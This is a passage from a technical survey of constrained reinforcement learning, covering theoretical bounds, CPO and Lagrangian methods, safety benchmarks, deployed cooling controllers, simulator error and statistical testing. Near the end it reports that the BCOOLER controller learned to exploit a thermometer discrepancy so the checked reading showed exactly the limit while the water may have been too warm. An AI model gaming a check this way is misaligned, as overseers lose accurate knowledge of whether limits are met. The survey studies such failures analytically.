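The table compares this bound with earlier ones. The optimistic bound, $SAT$, comes from R-MAX. The covering bound is based on how long random play takes to visit every state and action, and the planning-window bound ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps. Correlation measures how well a bound ranks the environments the algorithm solved. Accuracy measures how often a bound correctly predicts whether the algorithm will solve an environment.

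| Bound | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% | 76% |
| Optimistic | 0.26 | 0.31 | 67% | 77% |
| Covering | 0.35 | 0.27 | 72% | 85% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% | 86% |

The effective horizon predicts how environments rank in difficulty for PPO and DQN, two deep learning algorithms, about as well as either algorithm's results predict the other's (a correlation of 0.77). It improves on older bounds most clearly for PPO. Two of those bounds come within a percentage point of it at predicting whether DQN succeeds at all. The evidence is also mixed for 77 grid worlds with extra rewards to guide the learner. The correlation between the effective horizon's predicted changes in difficulty and the actual changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, compared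 with 0.20 and 0.70 for the planning-window bound.

This explains past success, but it would be hard to use as a guarantee that a new machine will succeed. Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of the environment, and anyone with that table can compute the best policy directly. Laidlaw and colleagues also note that the effective horizon ignores generalisation, the learner's ability to apply what it has learned in one state to another.

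*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, addresses randomness and generalisation together. Its algorithm, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), also explores at random, but it replaces GORP's averages with regression, which a neural network can perform. The theory requires the network to predict well only on data like its training data, which neural networks usually do.

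The tests used versions of the BRIDGE environments in which the previous action repeats with probability 0.25 at each step. More than half of these could still be approximately solved by always choosing the action that would be best if every later action were random. Where PPO and DQN both found an optimal policy, SQIRL also found one 85% of the time, and where both failed, it never succeeded. SQIRL did fail in some environments that PPO or DQN solved, so the explanation of their success is incomplete.

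### Adding a limit to the effective horizon

Both papers define the effective horizon only for reward. A constrained version could use the combined reward $r-\lambda c$, since the primal-dual loop solves an ordinary MDP for each value of the multiplier $\lambda$. The pump example shows how this might fail.

Without a limit, one step of lookahead followed by random play correctly selects always-fast. At a penalty of 0.7, the cautious policy is better, with a value of 4.72 against 4.27, but the rule still selects always-fast. Random play slows the pump at half of all steps, so the rule underestimates how long overheating lasts. It needs three steps of lookahead to find the cautious policy at a penalty of 0.7, and five at 0.62.

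The loop settles at a price of 0.61, where the two policies have equal true values. As the price approaches 0.61, the advantage of the better action shrinks toward zero, so identifying that action takes more lookahead and more precise estimates. A definition that accepts near-optimal policies could avoid part of this problem, because choosing the wrong action in a near-tie loses little.

For the pump, the one-step rule would lead to the right mixture. The loop would raise the penalty to 0.86, where the rule switches between always-fast and the cautious policy, and then mix the two in the correct proportion. In a larger environment, the rule might not produce the right policies at any penalty.

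## Do deep reinforcement learning algorithms inherit the guarantees?

Deep reinforcement learning algorithms for constrained problems use updates based on theorems, but their implementations don't meet the theorems' conditions. Most of these algorithms belong to one of two families. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits the predicted cost of each new policy. Lagrangian methods add a weighted penalty for cost to the objective and adjust the weight during training, as in the primal-dual loop described earlier.

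### CPO's guarantee for a single update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to respect the limit, not just the last one. This requires predicting a new policy's cost before running it. CPO predicts it from data about the current policy $\pi_k$, using the cost advantage $A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)$. This is the extra cost of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then returning to $\pi_k$, compared with following $\pi_k$ throughout. The new policy solves

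$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\left[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi_k}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\left[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\le b,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The averages use the new policy's actions but the states that the current policy visits. Since the new policy will visit somewhat different states, the predicted cost can be wrong. The last condition, the trust region, keeps the error small by limiting how differently the two policies choose their actions on average. (This $\delta$ is a distance and has nothing to do with the failure probability $\delta$ in earlier theorems.)

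Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's true cost is at most

$$b+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected cost, in any single state, from using the new policy for one step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the factor in front of $\varepsilon_C$ is $0.1414\times0.99/0.0001$, or about 1,400. If a step costs at most 1, no policy has a discounted cost above 100. Once $\varepsilon_C$ reaches 0.07, the theorem therefore allows the worst policy there is. To keep the overshoot below 1 with $\varepsilon_C=1$, the user would have to set $\delta$ to about $5\times10^{-9}$, two million times smaller.

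The actual error can be far smaller than the bound. Suppose a policy runs the pump fast whenever it is cool and with probability 0.3 when it is hot. With $\gamma=0.9$, its cost is 3.81, against a limit of 4. An exact CPO update with $\delta=0.01$ raises the probability to 0.364. The theorem allows a cost of up to 4.62, but the new policy's true cost is 4.01.

Even exact CPO updates would not guarantee a near-optimal final policy. The theorem bounds how much reward one update can lose, but not how far the final policy is from the best permitted one or how many samples are needed to get there.

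### From the update to the program

Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that always respects the limit. It charges the new policy for every departure from the old one, and when $\gamma$ is close to 1 the charge is so high that the policy hardly moves. CPO uses the trust region instead to allow larger steps, which is where the possible overshoot comes from. The program then makes further approximations:

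1. It estimates the advantages and the current cost from sampled episodes. The bound leaves out this error, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) acknowledges for both CPO and its own extension of the theorem.
2. It treats reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters, and the distance between policies as quadratic.
3. It finds the step with an approximate method, because the exact solution would require inverting a matrix with one row per parameter.
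4. It shortens the step until the constraint appears to hold, judging by estimates from the same data.
5. If the policy has broken the limit and no permitted step exists, it takes a step that only reduces cost. The theorem does not cover this case.

To compensate, Achiam and colleagues trained a model to predict the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, and they added this probability to the cost as a safety margin.

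The experiments with CPO used simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. Results were averaged over five randomly seeded training runs for the simplest robot and ten for the others. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit. A primal-dual method with the same trust region usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. In one task, its cost stayed roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, then jumped because the method's penalty on cost was too low for the new behaviour.

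### Where Lagrangian methods leave the proof

PPO-Lagrangian applies the deep learning algorithm PPO to the combined advantage $A_r-\lambda A_c$ and raises or lowers $\lambda$ depending on the measured cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that this takes relatively little new code. It differs from the algorithms with sample bounds at almost every step:

| In the theorem | In PPO-Lagrangian |
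|---|---|
| For each price, the learner finds the best policy | The network takes a few small steps from its previous policy |
| Values come from a table or from exactly linear features | Neural networks estimate them, with unknown errors |
| The price responds to a cost computed in the model | The price responds to average costs in recent episodes |
| The output is a mixture of all rounds' policies | The output is the latest policy |
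| Formulas set the step sizes and the number of rounds | A person tunes them |

Because of the first difference, the policy may lag far behind changes in the Lagrange multiplier. The second makes the hardness results of the previous section relevant. If each state has its own multiplier, a network has to represent the multipliers too. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient steps on such a network differ from the multiplier updates in the theory.

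Evaluation can also change the policy. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) trained stochastic policies but tested them with deterministic actions. For the pump with a limit of 6, the best policy runs a hot pump fast with probability 0.78. If the operator always takes the more likely action, the pump always runs fast and its cost is 8.18, which exceeds the limit.

The benchmarks also mix discounted and undiscounted costs. For example, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) trains with $\gamma=0.99$ but limits the undiscounted cost of an episode, which often lasts 1,000 steps. With that discount, a cost 500 steps ahead counts for less than one per cent of an immediate one.

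### Why the cost swings around the limit

The multiplier adds up past violations. It rises while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost comes back down to the limit. The policy then keeps becoming more cautious. The multiplier returns to its earlier value only after the cost has been below the limit by as much, in total, as it was above.

A small model shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the correct Lagrange multiplier is 2. The multiplier starts at 2 and the policy's cost starts at 35. Each update lowers the cost by 5 for every unit by which the multiplier exceeds 2, and raises the multiplier by 0.02 for every unit of cost above the limit. By the sixth update the cost is below the limit, but the multiplier has reached 2.81, so the cost keeps falling, to 8.5. By then the multiplier has dropped below 2, so the cost rises again and peaks at 52, above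 its starting value.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the usual update as what engineers call integral control, which responds only to accumulated error. They added terms for the current error and its rate of change, as many industrial controllers do. With $e_k$ for the excess cost at update $k$, such a controller sets the price to

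$$\lambda_k=\left(K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_P\,e_k+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\right)_+.$$

The middle term drops to zero as soon as the cost is back at the limit, while the last term raises the penalty when the cost is climbing, even before it reaches the limit. If the model above adds 0.06 to the penalty for each unit by which the cost currently exceeds the limit, the cost falls only to about 20 and next peaks at 26.6, after which the swings die out.

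*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The usual update and the PID version are special cases of this controller. So far the evidence for it comes only from simulations.

### Making the last policy converge

A controller reduces the swings, but there is no proof that the last policy is near-optimal. Theorists have approached the same problem by changing the objective. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) add a bonus for randomness to the reward, as Müller and colleagues did in the work on strong violation described earlier. Lu, Lin and colleagues also object to mixtures on practical grounds, because mixtures require storing every intermediate policy.

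The pump example shows why this helps. Without the bonus, the best policy jumps from always-fast to cautious as the Lagrange multiplier passes 0.61. With it, the probability of running a hot pump fast falls gradually as the multiplier rises. At some value of the multiplier, that probability is close to the 0.36 that the limit of 4 requires. The bonus must be small, because it also makes the policy random in states where randomness only reduces reward.

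*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gave early bounds on how fast the last policy converges, where previous results had only shown that it eventually does. According to Lu and colleagues, the faster of its rates depends on constants that may be unbounded. Many earlier results also assumed that learning can start in any state. Lu and colleagues remove that assumption and compare methods by the number of policy-gradient evaluations they need:

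| Method | Evaluations needed | Increase when $\varepsilon$ is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | 1,024 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per price | $1/\varepsilon^{5}$ | 32 times |
| The same, starting from a well-trained policy | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 times |
| Lu and colleagues, nearly solving the problem for each price | $1/\varepsilon^{2}$ | 4 times |

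The versions that take one policy step per Lagrange multiplier update have the same basic structure as PPO-Lagrangian, so the theory is now somewhat closer to practice. But the proofs cover tabular policies and policies built on fixed features, not neural networks that learn their own features. For policies built on fixed features, the approximation error must be at most of order $\varepsilon^4$, or about one part in ten thousand when $\varepsilon=0.1$. The algorithm also uses each policy's true expected cost, whereas a deep RL algorithm has only an estimate.

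### Safety Gym reversed the first result

Two years after the CPO paper, its first author helped test the method again on harder tasks. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 constrained environments. In each, one of three simulated robots has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The layout changes at the start of every episode.

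An episode lasts 1,000 steps, of which at most 25 may be unsafe on average. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged one for 100 million, with three seeds per environment. In the table, PPO, which ignores unsafe steps, scores 1 on every measure. Final violation is how far the finished policy exceeds the limit, and training cost counts every unsafe step from the start of training.

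| Algorithm | Reward | Final violation | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.27 |

CPO's final constraint violation was more than half that of an algorithm that ignored the limit. Ray and colleagues say this contradicts the 2017 result. They attribute the discrepancy to CPO's approximation errors and infer that the new environments are harder. However, they tested a somewhat weaker version of CPO, without the learned safety margin. The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit, even though they have no guarantee for each update.

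However, they gave up much of the reward, and they earned almost none on the four-legged robot, which PPO without a constraint learned to control. A final violation near zero also doesn't mean that training was safe, since a run that met the limit exactly from beginning to end would still include 250,000 unsafe steps in 10 million. Ray and colleagues note that learners of this type have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them, which makes these learners unsuitable for the safe exploration discussed earlier.

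### The newer comparisons

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) maintained and extended these environments, and many later papers use its version. Some also tighten the cost limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) trained every standard algorithm in its comparisons for 20 million steps with five seeds and a limit of zero. Because costs can't be negative, an expected cost of zero allows almost no unsafe runs. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested its method on Safety-Gymnasium and related suites, and reports that most algorithms struggled to find a consistently safe policy because of oscillations near the limit.

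Tomilin and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. Their benchmark, CRAX, has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty and runs on a graphics processor, so they could train each algorithm for 500 million steps with ten seeds. The cost limit was again 25 per episode. They tested each final policy on 128 episodes and did not include CPO. The table shows in how many of the 24 combinations of task and level each algorithm finished below the limit, its highest average cost, and how often it earned the most reward among the safe algorithms.

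| Algorithm | Below the limit | Highest final cost | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 of 24 | 25.3 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 32.5 | 6 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 19 | 26.5 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 29.0 | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 | 36.3 | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 12 | 418 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | 6 | 480.5 | 1 |
| PPO, no constraint | 3 | 1,244.7 | 2 |

FOCOPS, like CPO, keeps each update within a trust region. P3O raises a penalty while the cost is too high, and CRPO alternates between improving reward and reducing cost. Several violations of the cost limit were small. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit once, by 0.3, and the PID version never exceeded it by more than 1.5.

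The record on reward is much weaker. In the hardest version of one navigation task, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 7.0 at a cost of 18.8, while P3O earned 56.0 at a cost of 23.5. Both policies were safe, but PPO-Lagrangian's earned only an eighth as much reward, so it was far from optimal. In a task where the robot pushes a block, changing one PPO setting raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 81 with almost no change in cost. With camera images as input, the constrained methods earned less reward and still didn't reliably meet the cost limit.

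Final costs also don't show whether an algorithm exceeded the cost limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues therefore averaged the excess over the limit across all of training, without letting safe periods offset unsafe ones. In a task where a humanoid robot has to stay below a set speed, all four algorithms they compared on this measure ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself.

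An average over test episodes can hide a minority of dangerous episodes. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* used PPO-Lagrangian to train policies for a simulated car, for one or two million steps with three seeds, and tested each policy on 200 episodes. The cost stayed within the limit in 79% of episodes, but in 13% it was more than four times the limit.

### How much can ten seeds establish?

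Results vary widely between seeds. In CRAX, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average score to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it still extended about 30% with twenty seeds. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than twenty because the first three runs happened to agree. The Safety Gym results use three seeds per environment, although the averages over 18 environments are more reliable than the result from any single environment.

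A PAC theorem with $\delta=0.05$ guarantees that a learning run fails with probability at most 5%. If ten runs all succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. Establishing a rate below 5% takes 59 successes in a row, and the result applies only to that task with those settings.

### Does the theory still improve the algorithms?

A researcher could accept all this and still defend the theorems as a guide to design, with proofs identifying which changes should help and experiments testing whether they do. But the change with the best experimental evidence, the PID multiplier, comes from control theory rather than from a sample bound. In CRAX, it led to less violation during training than the plain multiplier on every task where either broke the limit, but it was slightly over the limit more often at the end of training. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant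 difference between the PID method and a plain Lagrangian one, even after extensive tuning.

The evidence for the randomness bonus is suggestive but less direct. Practical algorithms often include such a bonus, and Tomilin and colleagues varied its size in PPO-Lagrangian with three seeds. In a task with a robot arm, removing the bonus led to a final cost of 32.0 and a reward of 11.8, while a larger bonus than usual led to a cost of 24.3 and a reward of 117.3. In two other tasks, the cost was below 25.1 at every setting, and only the reward improved. The bonus also makes the robot explore more, so it's unclear whether the improvements come from exploration or from the stability that the last-iterate theorems predict. On a problem with one state and two actions, Lu and colleagues' method reaches the limit and stays there, while the method they compare it with oscillates.

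Algorithms that come with proofs don't reliably perform best. CRPO was introduced with a convergence guarantee, but in CRAX it met the limit less often than PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Sauté implements a method designed to be safe in almost every run. In *Saute RL*, that method had an average cost of 0.22 on one driving task, compared with 13.7 for the PID method, but in CRAX, PPO-Sauté broke the limit in 18 of 24 cases. Tomilin and colleagues found that it was very sensitive to one setting and, depending on the value, either ignored the limit or earned almost no reward.

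A user who needs a guarantee about the finished policy can get one by testing it, without any theorem about learning. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and no step costs more than 1. After about 1.5 million independent test episodes, the true expected cost is at most 1 above the measured average, with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution of costs. Those episodes take 25 minutes at the million steps per second that CRAX reaches on its fastest tasks. The test has to use the policy exactly as it will run, and the guarantee applies only in the simulator. Testing the policy also doesn't show how much reward a better one would earn.

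## What keeps deployed reinforcement learning systems within their limits?

Engineers who run reinforcement learning on real equipment rely on hand-written bounds, conventional controllers and people who can switch the learner off. None of the industrial systems below depends on a sample-complexity theorem.

Well-documented deployments are still rare. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced further than the evidence from working plants. Researchers also disagree about which deployed systems count as reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) includes Google's data-centre cooling, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) excludes it unless a public first-hand source shows that the controller isn't simply planning with a predictive model.

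### Limits written into the code

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two three-month trials of a controller called BCOOLER. It ran the chiller plants of a university and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it read 50 sensor values and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and pump flows. It used about 9% less energy than the existing rule-based controller at the university and 13% less in the other building.

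Of BCOOLER's limits, 59 applied to the settings it chose. It could check these limits before using a setting, so it generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied all 59 and chose only among those. Another 24 limits applied to later sensor readings, such as a water temperature that must stay at or below 45°F. Ten neural networks predicted these readings for each combination, and BCOOLER discarded the combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeded the limit. For example, if the average prediction is 44.2°F, the combination passes with a standard deviation of 0.5°F but fails with a standard deviation of 1°F.

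This is the same pessimism about cost that the safe-exploration theorems use, but without their proof. Networks that learned from the same data can all agree and all be wrong. BCOOLER therefore had several safeguards behind it:

- If no combination passed, or if a reading broke its limit by more than a set tolerance, control went back to the rule-based controller automatically.
- Staff could switch BCOOLER off at any time, and only the building-management company could switch it on again.
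- The building's own control system checked every action and could change it.
- A hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run. Chillers could switch on or off at most once every two hours, while the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead.

Luo and colleagues report that the sensor readings met their limits "most of the time", about as often as under the rule-based controller. Some violations occurred because the limits were set too tight, and both controllers broke them until the engineers relaxed them. At other times the limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action. The facility managers could easily recognise a violation, but they had never had to write every limit as a formula.

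The sample bounds would have been little help, because a plant that produces about 300 samples a day would need 9,000 years to collect the $10^9$ samples in the earlier example with 100 states. Months of data were enough for BCOOLER because engineers supplied much of the missing knowledge. They picked the 50 useful readings out of 176 and tested whether the networks' predictions responded correctly to each setting. They also stopped training on the rule-based controller's records because that controller rarely varied its settings, even though these records were about ten times as plentiful as the other data.

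### Three hours of exploration or twenty months of records

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, had found the same weakness in old records. Their controller regulated temperature and air pressure on the server floor of a large data centre. It first varied fan speeds and valve openings at random for three hours, or 360 steps of 30 seconds. Each control had to stay within a range that past operation had shown to be safe and could change only by a limited amount per step. The controller learned a linear model of the room from these data. When it instead used a model trained on a week of records from the existing controllers, which was 56 times as much data, running costs were about 7% higher under similar conditions.

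Lazic and colleagues considered methods with proven regret bounds, but they call the optimistic ones "highly impractical" because finding the most favourable plausible model is computationally intractable, and they object that most of the others make unrealistic assumptions about stability. Their own controller enforced strict limits only on the fans and valves. It had targets for temperature and pressure, and both were close to target in 86% of readings (within 0.25°C for temperature). This figure shows accurate control but doesn't measure how often a reading exceeded an upper limit.

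In a commercial data centre in China, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy entirely on records, 20 months from one server room and 15 from another. The air supplied to the servers had to stay below 25°C. Their learner had no explicit constraint. Instead, the reward included a penalty for each temperature sensor, proportional to

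$$\ln\left(1+e^{T-25}\right),$$

where $T$ is the reading. This is 0.31 at 24 degrees, 0.69 at 25 and 1.31 at 26, so the penalty starts below the limit and then rises by about 1 per degree. Nothing in the formula rules out 26 degrees if the energy saved is worth more than the penalty.

Deploying the policy in stages added protection. The data centre's operator first let it control 4 of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room while conventional controllers ran the rest, then expanded its control to 6 units and finally to all of them. Before a policy could control anything, Zhan and colleagues evaluated it on recorded data and inspected the actions it proposed. The system also averaged each action with the four before it to avoid sudden changes.

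The reported energy savings were 14 to 21%, with no violations in 2,000 hours. But in a two-week comparison, the conventional controllers also kept the air below 25°C, so the limit may have been easy to meet. In a more demanding test, on a small rig with a limit of 22°C, two other learning algorithms broke the limit, while the new policy met it throughout its six-hour runs.

Industry has also used the constrained formulation itself. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, four coal-fired power plants in China have used DeepThermal, a system that controls combustion by solving a CMDP from historical data. The experiments lasted only 1 to 1.5 hours.

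### Training in a simulator

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021. A learned policy sets how much air the fans supply, and the existing control system continues to regulate temperature and humidity. Meta considered learning on the live system too risky, so it trained the policy in a physics simulator, starting from conditions recorded in real buildings. The simulator also allowed training on weather and server loads that the records didn't contain. Meta reports 20% less fan energy, 4% less water and temperatures that never left the permitted range. It doesn't say how many hours the temperature claim covers or compare the simulator's predictions with the buildings' readings.

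Violations matter less in video compression because an encoder, unlike a chiller plant, can start again if it misses its target. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022) trained a policy to decide how coarsely to compress a video, subject to a target bitrate. At the same quality, files were on average 6.28% smaller than with the standard encoder's own method, and the policy kept to the target better.

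A robot arm can damage itself within a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to intervene. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, therefore change what the learner's actions mean. Their method, ATACOM, requires a formula $k(s)\le0$ that describes the safe states $s$, and a model of how the robot moves. It adds a variable $\mu\ge0$ for the remaining margin, so that

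$$k(s)+\mu=0,$$

and converts every action the learner picks into a movement that preserves this equation. In a simple version, the arm's speed towards an edge can't exceed the remaining distance per second. An arm 10 centimetres away may then approach at 10 centimetres per second, and an arm 1 centimetre away at 1 centimetre per second, so it never crosses the edge.

The learner can then explore freely, even at random. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues used ATACOM to continue training a policy on a real robot that plays air hockey. They prove that constraint violations stay bounded if disturbances are bounded. This result from control theory relies on known dynamics. It doesn't specify how many samples are needed or guarantee a near-optimal policy.

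| System | Training data | What enforces the limits | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | live plant data | code, predictions, a fallback controller, staff | readings within limits "most of the time" |
| Lazic and colleagues | three hours of exploration | code for fans and valves, replanning every 30 seconds | close to both targets in 86% of readings |
| Zhan and colleagues | 15 to 20 months of records | a penalty in the reward, a gradual takeover | no violations in 2,000 hours |
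| Meta | a physics simulator | existing temperature and humidity control | temperatures never out of range |
| Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues | pre-training, then a real robot | a restricted set of movements | a proof that violations stay bounded |

### From the simulator to the machine

More samples don't correct errors in the simulator itself. Suppose a simulator gives a cool pump a 0.4 probability of heating up when it runs fast, while the true probability is 0.5. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a cost limit of 4, a learner with unlimited simulated data would choose the always-fast policy with probability 0.26 and the cautious policy otherwise. This mixture's expected cost is exactly 4 in the simulator but 4.43 on the real pump.

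To see how such errors grow, imagine running the simulator and the machine side by side under the same policy. If the simulator misplaces at most a share $p$ of the probability at each step, one can pair the two runs so that they separate with probability at most $p$ per step. Once they have separated, their costs can differ by up to 1 on every remaining step. Over $H$ steps the expected costs therefore differ by at most

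$$p\left[(H-1)+(H-2)+\dots+1\right]=\frac{pH(H-1)}{2}.$$

With $p=0.001$, that is about 5 for 100 steps and 20 for 200 steps. Doubling the horizon quadruples the possible error.

The discounted version of this bound is $\gamma p/(1-\gamma)^2$. For the pump it gives 9, far more than the actual error of 0.43, because the simulator is wrong about only one situation and the two runs soon match again. The strict example with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\zeta=1$ required the cost to be accurate to within 0.01. This bound guarantees that accuracy only if the simulator's probabilities are correct to about one part in a million.

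Errors can grow even faster in machines with continuous positions and speeds. Suppose a model mispredicts each step by 1 millimetre and the dynamics multiply any existing error by $L$ at each step. After $h$ steps the error can reach $1+L+\dots+L^{h-1}$ millimetres. Over 50 steps that is 1 centimetre for $L=0.9$ and 5 centimetres for $L=1$, but more than a metre for $L=1.1$. The drone in Prajapat and colleagues' work must leave room for this accumulated error around its planned path, so it flies cautiously at first and takes a more direct route as its model improves.

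Every new measurement also removes the accumulated error, so Lazic and colleagues' controller carries out only the first step of each plan before it measures and plans again. BCOOLER's 15-minute forecasts cover just three steps, and they were too short to help it decide when to switch chillers.

### Planning for every plausible machine

A robust CMDP builds the simulator's uncertainty into the problem. The engineer specifies a set $\mathcal U$ of transition probabilities that might be the true ones, and the planner solves

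$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal U}V_r^{\pi,P}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal U}V_c^{\pi,P}\le b.$$

Suppose the pump's engineer trusts the simulator's heating probability of 0.4 to be within 0.2 of the true value. The planner must then allow for a probability of up to 0.6, so it gives always-fast a weight of only 0.10. On the real pump, where the probability is 0.5, this mixture has a cost of 3.61 and a reward of 7.21. The best policy for the real pump earns 7.44, so robustness reduces the reward by 3%.

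The guarantee holds only if the real machine belongs to $\mathcal U$. If worn bearings raise the heating probability to 0.7, the same mixture has a cost of 4.34, which exceeds the limit. A larger set would cover this case but reduce the reward further.

Robust planning is also harder, because the worst model for the reward may differ from the worst model for the cost, so the planner can't in general reduce the problem to one ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$. Wendl and colleagues call the search for the worst model intractable in their setting and use a penalty on uncertainty instead. In their theorem, the penalty is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a state of four numbers, noise of 0.1 and the other constants equal to 1, each unit of uncertainty adds 2,970 units of cost per step. To keep the total penalty below 1, the model would have to predict the next state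 to within about 0.000003.

### What a clean record proves

Testing the finished policy on the real machine avoids the simulator's errors. If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. This is below 5% when $p$ exceeds about $3/n$, because $e^{-3}\approx0.05$. If all $n$ trials succeed, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

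To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,740 in total. These numbers don't depend on the number of states, the size of the network or the training method, so they are the same for a pump with two states and a car with a camera.

Rare failures still take a long time to rule out. Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it does better, a self-driving car would have to go $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

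The calculation assumes that the policy stays the same during and after the test. If an update changes how the car drives, the count starts again. BCOOLER retrained every day, so three months of testing covered about one policy for each day it ran. Its record is evidence about the whole system of learner, safeguards and staff, but much weaker evidence about any single policy.

The trials must also represent the conditions the policy will face. If Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours were independent trials of one policy, they would rule out a rate above one violation every four weeks. But for most of that time the policy controlled only some of the cooling units. In the main comparison, the runs with full control lasted 24 hours in one room and 55 in the other, both in autumn. Those 79 hours rule out only rates above about one violation a day. They can't show what would happen in a heatwave or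 after the equipment has changed. Luo and colleagues saw chillers lose efficiency as dirt built up, and saw sensors drift from their settings.

Choosing among policies by their test results also weakens the evidence. If an engineer tests twenty unreliable policies, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The engineer should therefore test the policy that passed again on new trials.

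A fallback controller can make testing much faster. Suppose a learned policy needs rescue less than once in 1,000 hours, and the fallback fails in fewer than 1 in 100 rescues. Together they fail less than once in 100,000 hours. Testing that rate directly would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, while testing the two parts takes about 3,000 hours and 300 rescues, with a combined confidence of at least 90%. The rescues must start from situations that the learned policy actually gets into, because the fallback can't prevent a failure if the room is already too hot when it takes over.

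The test must also be able to detect a failure. In one of Luo and colleagues' plants, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one used to check the water against its 45°F limit. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the second thermometer would read exactly 45°F. If the second thermometer was the faulty one, the water was at 47°F, and neither the test record nor a fallback that used the same thermometer would have shown the violation.

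## Do the guarantees reach language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Since 2023, researchers have treated training chat models as a constrained problem, and a theorem from 2025 bounds both the lost reward and the constraint violation. But for a language model of realistic size, the bound is too large to guarantee anything. Most of the assumptions behind the older theorems also fail for agents that use software tools.

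### Separate scores for help and harm

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. PPO or a similar algorithm then trains the language model to earn a high predicted reward. The usual assumption about annotators, the Bradley–Terry model, is that they prefer reply $y$ to reply $y'$ with probability

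$$\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

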